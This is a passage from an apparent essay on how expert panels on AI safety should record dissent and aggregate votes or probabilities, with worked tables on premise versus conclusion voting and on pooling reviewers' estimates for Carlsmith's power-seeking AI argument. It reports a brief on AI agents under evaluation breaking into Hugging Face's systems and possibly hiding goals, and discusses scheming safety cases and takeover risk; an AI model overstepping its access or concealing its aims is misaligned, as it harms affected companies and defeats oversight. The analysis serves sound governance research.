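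The panel does report disagreement, but mostly among people outside the panel. It does this most clearly for the economy, setting out forecasts that range from a productivity gain of under 1% in ten years to a tenfold rise in output under full automation. It adds that in one large survey most of the disagreement was about what would happen within a given scenario for AI progress, and little was about which scenario would occur. A finance ministry can see from this where experts differ. The panel is much vaguer about elections. It writes that some experts link recent cases to AI-enabled interference and others contest this, but it doesn't explain who they are, how many there are or what evidence divides them.

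Elsewhere the panel resolves a conflict it could have left open. One set of American data shows a relative fall of about 15% in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, while Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel treats the contrast as evidence that the same technology has different effects under different institutions. That may be right, but the American figure covers only that narrow group of young workers, so some of the gap may come from differences in what the researchers measured.

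Within a week of the report's publication, researchers at Umeå University in Sweden objected that the panel had smoothed over differences it had a mandate to record (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*). They asked the panel to publish its threshold for consensus, its treatment of minority positions and summaries of its meetings. Their concern is partly about influence. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, four members have their main jobs at big American technology companies. Without a record of who objected to what, outsiders can't tell whether those members softened the text or were its strictest critics.

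Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, finds that the panel's definition of AI omits a viewpoint. In 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defined AI systems as pursuing "human-defined objectives". The panel describes systems that "perceive, learn and act" and leaves out the people who set their objectives. Salvaggio acknowledges that the panel elsewhere blames harm mainly on design and deployment decisions. A report has to use some definition, but a footnote could have mentioned the alternative.

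In September the panel published a brief on an incident at OpenAI, in which AI agents under evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a press release about the brief, presents two readings of the incident. The "default interpretation" is that people neglected basic cybersecurity. The more serious concern is that the way developers now train agents may lead them to acquire their own goals and then hide what they are doing.

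Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, think the brief gives far too much space to the second reading. In their view, the agents did what OpenAI built them to do, and existing liability law is reason enough to act. The brief does discuss liability, but it describes difficulties in applying it to advanced AI. It also reports that some experts find human extinction plausible, that others think it highly unlikely, and that no reliable estimate exists. Tucker and colleagues think even this isn't neutral, because it lends support to a contested story about catastrophe. A panel can therefore mention every view and still take a side through the order and space it gives them.

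The press release partly addresses the worry about outside control by stating that the panel's findings are not subject to UN review or approval, but it doesn't explain how 40 people agreed on the wording. In the panel's defence, it first met in March and had only four months to produce a preliminary report. The United Nations (2026) expects the first comprehensive report in 2027. Members may also fear pressure at home if their objections become public, although a panel can publish dissents anonymously.

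The International AI Safety Report, which the British government commissioned and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, started with clearer rules. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the first report's procedure. The writers had to explain where and why experts in the wider community disagree. An advisory panel of national nominees, with one from the United Nations, commented on drafts. If its members couldn't agree, the chair decided, and those who still objected could have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. The rules did not offer this right to the scientists who drafted the text and shared the credit for it.

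Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, considers that report the best available synthesis of evidence but wants a leading AI conference to run a separate process for forming consensus. The model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose authors seek agreement through repeated discussion rather than voting. If they can't agree, they can describe alternative interpretations, attach dissenting comments and express uncertainty in standard terms. Like an average, those terms can hide disagreement. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66% in IPCC usage, so it could describe a group who all say 70% or one split between 95% and 45%. Discussion can also end with an issue left out, as when the IPCC excluded future rapid changes in ice flow from its 2007 sea-level projections.

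Before the UN panel existed, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) proposed that an advisory council be able to amend such a panel's text by a two-thirds majority, sentence by sentence if necessary. That would bring back the discursive dilemma. Suppose a council of 40 votes on four sentences: the safeguards work, the monitoring works, security updates arrive in time, and at least one of those three claims is false. A different ten members reject each sentence and accept the other three. Each member's votes are consistent and each sentence passes with 30 votes, but the four sentences cannot all be true. The proposal also mentions notes of dissenting opinions, which would at least let readers see how the contradiction arose.

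### Somebody still has to decide

The Manushya Foundation, a human rights group, makes the opposite complaint about the UN report, mocking the panel for gesturing at a conclusion "without actually ever landing on one". A minister or executive who receives two incompatible risk estimates still has to act, and will end up weighting them privately. A panel that refuses to aggregate may only leave that job to someone with less expertise and a financial interest in the answer. The company with the AI agent, for example, could quote the misuse school's 0.4% and start selling.

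A public regulator can be required to publish which school of thought it relied on and why it set the other aside, so that courts and critics can dispute its reasoning. A company that judges its own product has no such duty unless the law creates one.

The authority could instead fix a rule before the panel meets. It might allow a sale only if every school that passes technical evaluation puts the risk below 1.5%. This still aggregates the judgments, since it adopts the highest estimate and gives the most worried school a veto, but everyone knows the rule in advance. Sometimes no rule is necessary because one plan satisfies all the schools, as the combination of vetting and permissions did. The company could also begin with a few customers and agree beforehand which observations would lead it to expand or stop. This works for harms that start small, but not for those that are catastrophic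 from the start.

Reporting a range of opinion can also make a fringe view look more widely held than it is. "Some experts think so and others disagree" could describe a panel split 20 to 20 or 39 to 1. Publishing the count would remove that ambiguity, but readers might then treat the count as a probability, which is the mistake Keith warned against. SSHAC has a better approach, in which evaluators make each proponent defend a model against the data and give no weight to a model that fails. The evaluators must record their reasons, so a scientist whose model they exclude can challenge them. This gives the evaluators a good deal of power, and they might dismiss a new kind of danger because there may be little data on it when someone first describes it.

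Visible dissent is useful to anyone who wants to delay a decision. "Doubt is our product," an executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote in 1969, and the industry spent decades presenting the link between smoking and cancer as an open question. Panels can partly protect themselves by requiring dissenters to disclose their interests and name the evidence that would change their minds. The rule that applies while experts disagree matters more, because it determines who gains from dissent. A company gains if it may sell its system until a panel agrees that the system is dangerous, whereas its competitors and opponents gain if it must wait until the panel agrees that the system is safe.

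## Which voting method is right more often

A regulator who needs a verdict rather than a range of opinions has to decide what the panel should vote on. Pettit defends premise votes mainly because they keep a group accountable, but a safety panel's first duty is to be right about the system. Mathematics can partly settle which method is right more often, starting from a theorem the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785.

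Condorcet's jury theorem concerns a group that votes on one yes-or-no question with a right answer. Suppose the group has an odd number of members, at least three, who make their errors independently. Each has the same chance *p* of being right, which is above one half but below 1. Then the majority is more likely to be right than any single member, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. For *n* members,

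P(majority is right) = sum of C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* members out of *n*. If eleven reviewers are each right 70% of the time, the chances that exactly six, seven, eight, nine, ten or eleven of them are right are 0.132, 0.220, 0.257, 0.200, 0.093 and 0.020. These add up to 0.922, so the majority is right 92% of the time.

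In *Democratic answers to complex questions*, Bovens and Rabinowicz (2006) apply the theorem to conclusions that depend on two premises. A shorter version, *Democracy and Argument*, uses the example of a university department that should give a candidate tenure only if the candidate is good at both teaching and research. Bovens and Rabinowicz assume that voters are equally competent on both premises, and that a voter's error on one premise doesn't change the chance of an error on the other.

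A proof shows that premise votes are always more likely than conclusion votes to reach the right answer for the right reasons. A conclusion vote does so only when a majority is right about both premises, and that majority would also carry each premise vote. Premise votes can also succeed when a different majority is right about each premise. If only the answer matters, premise votes still do better in most cases, but conclusion votes sometimes do better because voters can reach the right answer even when they are wrong about a premise.

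Hartmann and Sprenger (2011), in *Judgment aggregation and the problem of tracking the truth*, thought part of this comparison unfair. Bovens and Rabinowicz had counted a conclusion vote as wrong about the reasons unless more than half the voters agreed on a complete set of answers. Hartmann and Sprenger let the group adopt the most popular set instead, even without a majority, and found that premise votes still did better. They proved that if voters are independent and better than chance, no other procedure without a built-in bias towards some answer is as likely as premise voting to get every premise right. They add that its advantage over adopting the most popular set is often small.

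### Eleven reviewers and two layers of defence

Suppose the eleven reviewers assess a system with two layers, safeguards and monitoring, and each reviewer is right 70% of the time about whether a given layer works. The conjunctive safety case needs both layers to work, and the disjunctive one needs only one.

| Safety case | Layers that work | Is the system safe? | Premise votes approve | One reviewer approves | Conclusion votes approve |
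|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunctive | Both | Yes | 0.922² = 85% | 0.7² = 49% | 47% |
| Conjunctive | One | No | 0.922 × 0.078 = 7.2% | 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% | 1.5% |
| Disjunctive | One | Yes | 1 − 0.078 × 0.922 = 93% | 1 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 79% | 98.5% |
| Disjunctive | Neither | No | 1 − 0.922² = 15% | 1 − 0.7² = 51% | 53% |

The last column comes from Condorcet's formula, with *p* replaced by the chance that one reviewer approves. *The doctrinal paradox* (Alabert and Farré, 2018) calculates the same figures for the conjunctive case.

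Conclusion votes reject more than half of the safe systems in the conjunctive case because a reviewer must be right about both premises to approve one. Each reviewer approves a safe system only 49% of the time, so a larger panel would be more likely to reject it, and a very large panel would almost always do so. Reviewers need to be right more than about 71% of the time on each premise (the square root of one half) before adding more of them helps. With seven premises, they would need to be right about 91% of the time. At 70% accuracy per premise, eleven reviewers would approve a safe system with seven premises 57% of the time by premise votes and about once in 10,000 times by conclusion votes.

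Conclusion votes are better at stopping the unsafe system in the conjunctive case, partly because of reviewers' mistakes. If the safeguards work and the monitoring fails, a reviewer rejects the system 79% of the time but judges both layers correctly only 49% of the time. In the other 30%, the reviewer wrongly distrusts the safeguards and so reaches the right verdict even if they missed the fault in the monitoring.

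The better method therefore depends on how often systems are safe. Suppose each layer has the same chance of working, independently of the other. In the conjunctive case, eleven reviewers are right more often with conclusion votes if that chance is below about 26%. With three reviewers, the threshold is about 51%. Bovens and Rabinowicz likewise find that conclusion votes do best when voters are few, not very competent, and judging a conclusion that is rarely true.

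In the disjunctive case, conclusion votes become the riskier method. If both layers fail, a reviewer only has to be wrong about one of them to approve the system, and the panel approves it 53% of the time with conclusion votes, compared with 15% with premise votes. A regulator who adopted conclusion votes because they seemed cautious would make the panel less cautious about every system with a backup.

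AI companies use both kinds of argument. The template about cyberattacks is conjunctive at its top level, while Google DeepMind's argument about scheming is disjunctive, because it holds if the model lacks either stealth or awareness of its situation. To avoid wrong approvals, a panel choosing between the two methods should vote on the conclusion in the first case and on the premises in the second.

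Many safety cases mix the two forms, so the result of voting on premises can depend on which premises the panel votes on. Suppose a system is safe if an attack is either too hard for the model or blocked by its safeguards, and a leak is either unlikely or easy to contain. On a panel of three, one reviewer could accept the first half of each "either–or" claim and another could accept the second half. Each of the four halves would then fail by two votes to one, but both "either–or" claims would pass by two votes to one. The panel would reject the system if it voted on the halves and approve it if it voted on the "either–or" claims. Bovens and Rabinowicz give an abstract example of this problem and leave open how serious it is.

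### The cost of a wrong approval

A wrong approval may cause a catastrophe, while a wrong rejection usually means losing money, time and whatever good the system would have done. Alabert and Farré weigh the two error rates against each other. In the conjunctive case, switching from premise votes to conclusion votes lowers the rate of correct approvals by 37.7 percentage points and the rate of wrong approvals by 5.7 points. If safe systems and systems with one faulty layer are equally common, the switch is worthwhile when a wrong approval is at least 6.6 times as bad as a wrong rejection. If safe systems are nine times as common, a wrong approval has to be about 59 times as bad.

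More competent reviewers make conclusion votes harder to justify. If a system is equally likely to be safe or to have one faulty layer, Alabert and Farré's figures imply that conclusion votes are justified only when a wrong approval is much worse than a wrong rejection. It must be about 2.6 times as bad if reviewers are right 60% of the time, and 64 times as bad if they are right 90% of the time.

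Catastrophes could easily be that harmful, but the panel doesn't have to choose between these two methods. Alabert and Farré propose a compromise that approves a system only if the reviewers who accept both premises outnumber those who reject the first premise and also outnumber those who reject the second. *Voting procedures for complex collective decisions* (Bovens and Rabinowicz, 2004) considers a form of premise voting that accounts for the size of each majority. A simple way to do that is to require a larger majority on each premise.

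| Rule for the conjunctive case | Approves if both layers work | Approves if one layer fails |
|---|---|---|
| Six of eleven votes on each premise | 85% | 7.2% |
| Seven of eleven votes on each premise | 62% | 1.7% |
| Alabert and Farré's compromise | 60% | 2.1% |
| Six of eleven votes on the conclusion | 47% | 1.5% |
| Eight of eleven votes on each premise | 32% | 0.2% |

Requiring seven votes on each premise is better than the compromise on both counts. It also approves many more safe systems than conclusion votes do, with only slightly more wrong approvals. If wrong approvals are so harmful that even this small increase matters, requiring eight votes is better. So if every system is either safe or has one faulty layer, one of these two premise rules is better than conclusion votes, however harmful each kind of error is. In the disjunctive case, requiring seven votes for at least one layer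 also lowers wrong approvals, from 15% to 4%, but the panel then approves only 79% of the systems with one working layer.

Premise votes can do this because, in the model, the number of votes for each premise contains all the information the reviewers have about the system. It makes no difference which reviewers accepted both premises. Real reviewers may know something that the premises omit, as METR did about Claude Opus 4.6, and their votes on the conclusion would then add information. The case for conclusion votes is much stronger when the written argument is incomplete than when the panel only wants to be cautious.

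### Shared evidence, hard premises and specialists

Several of the model's assumptions are doubtful for AI reviews. The next table shows the results of changing one assumption at a time for the eleven reviewers in the conjunctive case. "Safe" means both layers work, and "unsafe" means one of them fails.

| Assumption | Premise votes approve safe system | Conclusion votes approve safe system | Premise votes approve unsafe system | Conclusion votes approve unsafe system |
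|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 85% | 47% | 7.2% | 1.5% |
| Evidence on each layer misleads everyone 10% of the time | 76% | 54% | 11% | 6.7% |
| Reviewers are right 90% of the time on safeguards and 55% on monitoring | 63% | 49% | 37% if the monitoring fails | 26% if the monitoring fails |
| Most reviewers understand only one layer | 89% | 38% | 5.4% | 1.6% |

Reviewers of the same AI system often rely on the same evaluations, many of which the company ran itself. In the table's second row, the evidence about each layer is sound 90% of the time. Each reviewer judges a layer correctly 75% of the time when the evidence is sound and 25% of the time when it is misleading. A reviewer is still right 70% of the time overall (0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25), but the majority is right on a premise only 87% of the time, down from 92%. Wrong approvals under conclusion votes more than quadruple, because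 one misleading evaluation can now lead most of the panel to err at once.

A larger panel can't fix this. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, proved that as a panel with shared evidence grows, the majority's accuracy approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading, here 90%. They think many expert panels share evidence in this way. With a very large panel, both methods would wrongly approve 9% of the systems with one faulty layer, which is the chance that the evidence is sound about the working layer and misleading about the broken one. A new, independent test of the monitoring would help much more than a twelfth reviewer.

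Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) also argue in *Jury Theorems* that the theorem's two main assumptions, independent errors and better-than-chance accuracy, are hard to satisfy together. The reviewers in this example are better than chance across all cases, but their errors are not independent. Looking only at cases with misleading evidence makes their errors independent, but in those cases the reviewers are not better than chance.

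Premises can also differ in difficulty. Reviewers may be able to test safeguards directly but have to guess whether monitoring would catch an attack that nobody has tried. In the third row, reviewers' average accuracy is 72.5%, slightly better than in the original model, yet a panel that votes on premises approves 37% of the systems whose monitoring fails. The panel could require more votes on the harder premise, but at 55% accuracy even a large majority is weak evidence. It would do better to gather more evidence on monitoring before voting.

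The last row describes five specialists in safeguards, five in monitoring and one generalist. Each specialist is right 90% of the time in their own field and 50% of the time in the other, and the generalist is right 70% of the time on both. Conclusion votes do worst here because every specialist has to guess on one of the two premises. If only the five specialists in each field vote on that field's premise, the panel approves 98% of safe systems and only 0.8% of unsafe ones. No other rule in the table comes close for this panel. A panel that counts only verdicts can't divide the work this way.

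But the panel has to know who the specialists are. Martini and Sprenger (2015) note in *Opinion Aggregation and Individual Expertise* that it is unclear how individual expertise should affect a group's judgment. Colson and Cooke found that reputation is a poor guide. A specialist may also have designed the safeguards and so have a reason to trust them.

### How often the dilemma arises

*A General Method for Deciding about Logically Constrained Issues* (Camps, Mora and Saumell, 2010) points out that, for a conjunctive argument, voting on the premises approves everything that voting on the conclusion approves. The difference between the two approval rates is therefore how often the dilemma arises. In the original eleven-reviewer model, the dilemma arises 38% of the time when the system is safe and 5.7% of the time when one layer fails. If the reviewers were right 90% of the time, it would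 arise for fewer than 1% of safe systems.

The dilemma doesn't always become rarer in larger groups. *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (Liu and Xia, 2021) allows any correlation between voters' underlying opinions and adds independent noise to each vote. If the average opinion is far from a contradictory result, the chance of the dilemma shrinks exponentially as the group grows. If the group is nearly tied on some question, the chance may shrink only in inverse proportion to the square root of the group's size, or not at all. For example, if voters flip a coin for each of two premises, the chance rises from 9% with three voters to 22% with eleven and nearly 25% with very many.

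Real arguments have more than two premises. In *Inconsistent belief aggregation in diverse and polarised groups*, Kopecky and Betz (2024) simulated groups of 51 members. A program generated networks of arguments about 20 propositions and gave each member a consistent set of opinions on all of them. Each group then took a majority vote on every proposition. Kopecky and Betz measured diversity by the chance that two randomly chosen members belong to different clusters of opinion, and polarisation by how unevenly the distances between members' opinions are spread. Polarisation is highest when the group consists of two opposed camps.

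| Score, from 0 to 1 | Groups with consistent majorities, by diversity | Groups with consistent majorities, by polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 95% | 92% |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 82% | 28% |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 44% | 30% |
| 0.75 to 1 | 29% | 79% |

Highly polarised groups usually reach consistent majorities because one large camp, whose members' opinions fit together, settles most of the questions. In a diverse group, different people form the majority on different questions, so the majority opinions can conflict. Adding arguments didn't reliably prevent this. When the arguments ruled out more combinations of opinions but still permitted several positions, the most diverse groups became more likely to contradict themselves.

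A polarised panel isn't necessarily better for a safety regulator, because the larger camp can be consistently wrong. Kopecky and Betz suggest that a diverse group could issue separate recommendations, or report only the parts on which its majorities are consistent. They don't recommend choosing experts for their consistency.

These percentages also don't estimate how often AI panels will face the dilemma. Kopecky and Betz generated groups to cover the whole range of diversity and polarisation, and real panels may cluster in one part of it. They counted any contradiction among the 20 propositions, including ones that would not affect a verdict on safety. Their simulated experts also have an opinion on every proposition, whereas a monitoring specialist might abstain on biology.

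The aviation example in *Formal Inconsistencies of Expertise Aggregation Techniques Commonly Employed in Engineering Teams* is even weaker evidence about frequency, because its safety case is "notional" and nobody observed a real panel voting this way. It still shows how the form of the question matters. The hazard is high-risk only if it is both major and frequent, so rejecting either premise is enough to argue for safety. Voting on the premises classifies the hazard as high-risk, but voting on the conclusion does not. The reverse happened in the example with three AI reviewers, where voting on the premises approved the system.

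### Votes worth recording

Liu and Xia attribute the shortage of evidence to a lack of datasets, since such group decisions are often rare, private and high-stakes. AI reviews have all three features. METR has published separate judgments on Anthropic's claims and on its conclusions. This is a good start, but most of these judgments were agreed on by one team and don't show how its members would have voted.

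To keep a useful record, the panel would write down the premises and how the conclusion depends on them before the review begins. Before any discussion and again after it, each reviewer would privately record a vote and a probability for every premise and for the conclusion, along with the evaluations they relied on. Anyone could then calculate what each voting method would have decided, whichever one the panel used.

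Someone would also have to find out which votes were right. Independent testers can check many premises directly, for example by trying to break the safeguards. They should also test rejected systems, because otherwise the record would contain wrong approvals but almost no wrong rejections, and the more cautious method would look better than it is. Checking the conclusion is harder, because months of safe use don't prove that a system was safe.

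If the original eleven-reviewer model is roughly right, the record could be informative fairly quickly. Among 50 safe systems and 50 with one faulty layer, the two methods would disagree about 22 times, and premise votes would be right in about 19 of those cases. If the methods almost never disagreed, a regulator could stop worrying about which to use.

The same record would show whether reviewers share their errors. If eleven reviewers are each right 70% of the time and err independently, nine or more will be wrong about the same premise only about once in 1,700 premises, compared with about once in 22 in the example with misleading evidence. Even one such mistake would therefore be a strong reason to suspect the evaluations the reviewers shared.

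## How averaging changes the result of a chain of premises

A panel that averages probabilities has to choose whether to average the experts' premises or their conclusions, just as a voting panel has to choose which to vote on. Suppose two experts assess a system that is safe only if its safeguards and its monitoring both work. Both experts think the two layers are independent, so each multiplies the probabilities that each layer works to get the probability that the system is safe.

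| | Safeguards work | Monitoring works | Both work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Expert 2 | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Mean | 50% | 50% | 41% |

If the panel averages the experts' conclusions, the system has a 41% chance of being safe. If it averages each premise first and then multiplies, the chance is 50% × 50% = 25%. The gap arises because expert 1 is high on both premises and expert 2 is low on both. For two premises,

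mean of the products = product of the means + covariance.

The covariance is the average, across experts, of each expert's deviation from the mean on one premise times their deviation on the other. Expert 1 is 0.4 above the mean on both premises and expert 2 is 0.4 below it on both, so the covariance is 0.16, the difference between 0.41 and 0.25.

The gap can also go the other way. If two experts each gave one layer a 90% chance of working and the other a 10% chance, but they trusted different layers, each would put the chance that both layers work at 9%. Averaging the premises first would still give 25%, nearly three times what either expert believes. The three reviewers in the first example had the same problem, since two of them doubted different layers.

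The 41% implies that the two layers are linked, although both experts consider them independent. If the safeguards have a 50% chance of working and there is a 41% chance that both layers work, then the monitoring has an 82% chance of working when the safeguards do. Pivato cites a proof by Lehrer and Wagner that a weighted average is guaranteed to preserve independence only if one person has all the weight.

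Whether this link is real depends on why the experts disagree. Suppose exactly one of them understands the company, and the panel doesn't know which. If the panel then learned that the safeguards work, the chance that expert 1 is the one to trust would rise from 50% to 90%, because expert 1 thought this likely. The monitoring would have a 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 10% = 82% chance of working, so the right answer for both layers is 50% × 82% = 41%. But if expert 1 could just as easily be right about the safeguards and wrong about the monitoring, learning that one layer works would not change the chance that the other does, and the right answer would be 25%.

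With logarithmic pooling, the panel still has to choose what to pool. Pooling the experts' conclusions gives 17%. Pooling each premise and multiplying the results gives 25%, and so does pooling the probabilities of all four combinations of working and failing layers. The answer therefore depends on whether the panel treats "not both" as one outcome or as three.

### Six premises about power-seeking AI

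A public set of expert reviews shows what happens in a longer argument. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, examined an argument that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2070. It concerns systems with three properties: they outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy; they make and carry out plans; and they understand what they could do with more power. The argument has six premises:

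1. It will become possible and affordable to build such systems.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
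6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, which drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity.

Each probability is conditional on the earlier premises being true, so one person can multiply all six without assuming that they are independent. Carlsmith's figures were 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, which multiply to about 5%. Carlsmith called this estimate highly unstable. Low and high guesses for the premises gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and by May 2022 Carlsmith's estimate had risen above 10%.

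Carlsmith's argument, like many safety cases, depends on every premise being true, but it concludes that AI is dangerous. Doubt about a premise therefore lowers the estimated danger, whereas in a safety case it lowers the estimated safety. An aggregation method that makes the product of the premises' probabilities too small would lead a panel to underestimate the danger in Carlsmith's argument and to judge a company's safety case too strictly.

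### Nine reviewers

Carlsmith's *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* includes a table of probabilities from twelve outside reviewers. Nine of them, including philosophers, AI researchers and an anonymous software engineer, gave a usable number for every premise.

| Reviewer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
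| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Anonymous engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2.3% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9.0% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 11.4% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30.0% |
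| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 43.5% |
| Median of column | 65% | 80% | 65% | 63% | 50% | 90% | 3.5% |
| Mean of column | 62% | 67% | 52% | 58% | 53% | 84% | 11.2% |

A panel could pool the nine products in the last column, or pool the answers to each premise and multiply the six results. The next table compares the two methods under three pooling rules, with and without Thorstad.

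| Rule | Combine the products | Combine each premise, then multiply | Combine the products, without Thorstad | Combine each premise, then multiply, without Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 3.5% | 9.6% | 6.3% | 10.9% |
| Mean | 11.2% | 5.6% | 12.6% | 7.8% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.3% | 4.6% | 5.2% | 10.1% |

With all nine reviewers, the results range from 1.3% to 11.2%. Combining the premises first nearly triples the risk if the panel uses medians and halves it if the panel uses means.

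Multiplying the premise medians gives 9.6%, which is higher than the products of six of the nine reviewers. This happens because one low number is enough to make a product small, and the reviewers gave their low numbers to different premises. The engineer gave at least 80% to three premises but only 10% to the fourth. Aschenbrenner was most doubtful about the first and fifth premises, and Garfinkel about the third. A premise's median doesn't depend on how low its lowest answers are, so most of these doubts disappear from the result. A regulator who accepted risks up to 5% would face a probabilistic version of the discursive dilemma, because five of the nine reviewers would consider this risk acceptable, but the premise medians would put it at almost twice the limit.

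The means fall because Kokotajlo and Lifland gave high numbers for almost every premise. Their two products make up 73% of the sum of all nine. Averaging each premise first mixes their high answers with other people's low ones at every step, so the multiplication no longer contains a run of high numbers.

Equal weights are also questionable for the later premises in Carlsmith's argument. Suppose one of the nine reviewers is right about the whole argument, and each is equally likely to be that person. If the first four premises came true, Kokotajlo would have given this a much higher probability than Thorstad, so the panel should trust Kokotajlo more on the fifth. Averaging the products does this automatically, because it is equivalent to reweighting the reviewers after each premise by the probability each gave it.

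| Premise | Mean with equal weights | Mean with weights updated on earlier premises |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 62% |
| 2 | 67% | 64% |
| 3 | 52% | 62% |
| 4 | 58% | 66% |
| 5 | 53% | 74% |
| 6 | 84% | 94% |
| Product | 5.6% | 11.2% |

By the fifth premise, Kokotajlo's weight has risen from 11% to 32%, and Thorstad's has fallen almost to zero. A panel that averages conditional probabilities with equal weights in effect assumes that it would learn nothing about its members from how well they predicted the first four premises.

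The geometric mean of odds is very sensitive to Thorstad's product, which is about one in 4.5 million. Removing Thorstad raises the pooled product from 1.3% to 5.2%, while the arithmetic mean barely changes. But Thorstad had reasons for the low figures. In the review, Thorstad asked for a more positive argument that AI systems with many different goals would seek power, and doubted that humans would lose power permanently. Thorstad's later paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*, raises five challenges to mathematical results that people use to support the claim about seeking power. It would be arbitrary to drop Thorstad only because the answer changes. A panel that uses the geometric mean of odds should at least publish the result with and without its most extreme member, so that readers know how much depends on one person's arguments.

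Leaving out the other three reviewers also affects the result. One gave no number for the sixth premise, and another gave none for the third. Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, estimated the risk from three premises instead of six and put it above 77%. The table also lists the reviewers' own overall estimates, which needn't equal the product of their premise probabilities. Those estimates average 13.6% for the nine reviewers and about 17% for all twelve. A panel that combines premises can include only experts who accept its way of dividing the argument, and those who reject it may also have unusual opinions about the risk.

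These probabilities are now useful mainly to illustrate the method. By late 2026 many forecasters expected very capable AI much sooner than they had when Carlsmith collected these reviews, so the 25% and 30% that two reviewers gave the first premise look too low.

### Superforecasters answer the question twice

Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Carlsmith worked, recommended a contract with the forecasting company Good Judgment for a further review. The company recruited 21 superforecasters, who answered separately and then debated the questions on a shared platform. In May 2023 their median probabilities for the six premises were 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%, which multiply to about 0.2%. When Good Judgment asked for the probability that all six premises were true, the median answer was 1%, about five times as high.

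The gap may exist because the superforecasters gave direct answers that were higher than the products of their own answers on the premises. Or each of them may have been consistent, and the gap may come from taking the median of each premise separately, although that step raised the result for the nine earlier reviewers instead of lowering it. The medians alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, so someone would have to multiply each superforecaster's own answers.

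The superforecasters also answered a separate pair of questions. Their median forecasts were a 40% chance that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070 and, if it did, a 6% chance that out-of-control AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Multiplying these gives 2.4%. This result extends 130 years further than the other two figures and uses a different definition of the technology, so it doesn't contradict them. But an official who received only one of the three figures would get a very different impression depending on which one it was.

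Carlsmith gave 95% to the sixth premise, that a permanent loss of human power would be a catastrophe. The superforecasters gave it 40%, so including it more than halved the superforecasters' product. But whether the premise is true is partly an ethical question. As Carlsmith acknowledges, someone might deny it because they expect the AI systems in charge to create a good future. A regulator would probably want to know the probability that humans lose power, about 0.5% on the superforecasters' figures, before any panel reduced it on ethical grounds.

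### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave each at most a 50% chance, which implied about a 2% chance of passing all six. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four stages, and prediction markets gave him about a 75% chance of passing the other two, while Silver's numbers implied 25%. Yudkowsky used this case in *The multiple stage fallacy* to warn against breaking an event into many stages and multiplying their probabilities.

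Yudkowsky blames three errors. People don't update enough when they imagine that the earlier stages have come true. If Trump had won the early contests, Silver's picture of the voters would have been wrong, so later wins should seem much more likely too. People also overlook other routes to the same outcome. And they prefer moderate probabilities, so anyone who lists enough stages can make almost any event look unlikely. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* adds that a low starting estimate for Trump may have been reasonable, since many people were surprised, and places the mistake in the probabilities for the last two stages.

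A panel makes something like the first error when it averages its members' probabilities for each premise with equal weights. Even if every member updates perfectly on the earlier premises, the panel doesn't update how much it trusts each member.

Soares applied the criticism to Carlsmith. Someone who tries to sound reasonably uncertain will give each premise about 50%, and so get about 1.6% with six premises and 12.5% with three, whatever the argument is about. Soares's own quick estimates came to 77% with three premises and 69% with six. Carlsmith had also tried a version with three premises, and it gave about 5%, the same as the version with six. This match is weak evidence against the criticism because Carlsmith deliberately kept the two sets of numbers consistent.

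Soares had a second objection, which may matter more for safety panels. Carlsmith listed conditions that must all hold for catastrophe, but someone could instead list conditions that must all hold for survival. Suppose humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy and researchers take it seriously. Moderate probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% then give survival only a 22.5% chance. Carlsmith correctly replied that survival doesn't strictly need all three. Similarly, a company that describes an attack as six steps and gives each step 50% can report a 1.6% risk, even though attackers may be able to skip some of the steps.

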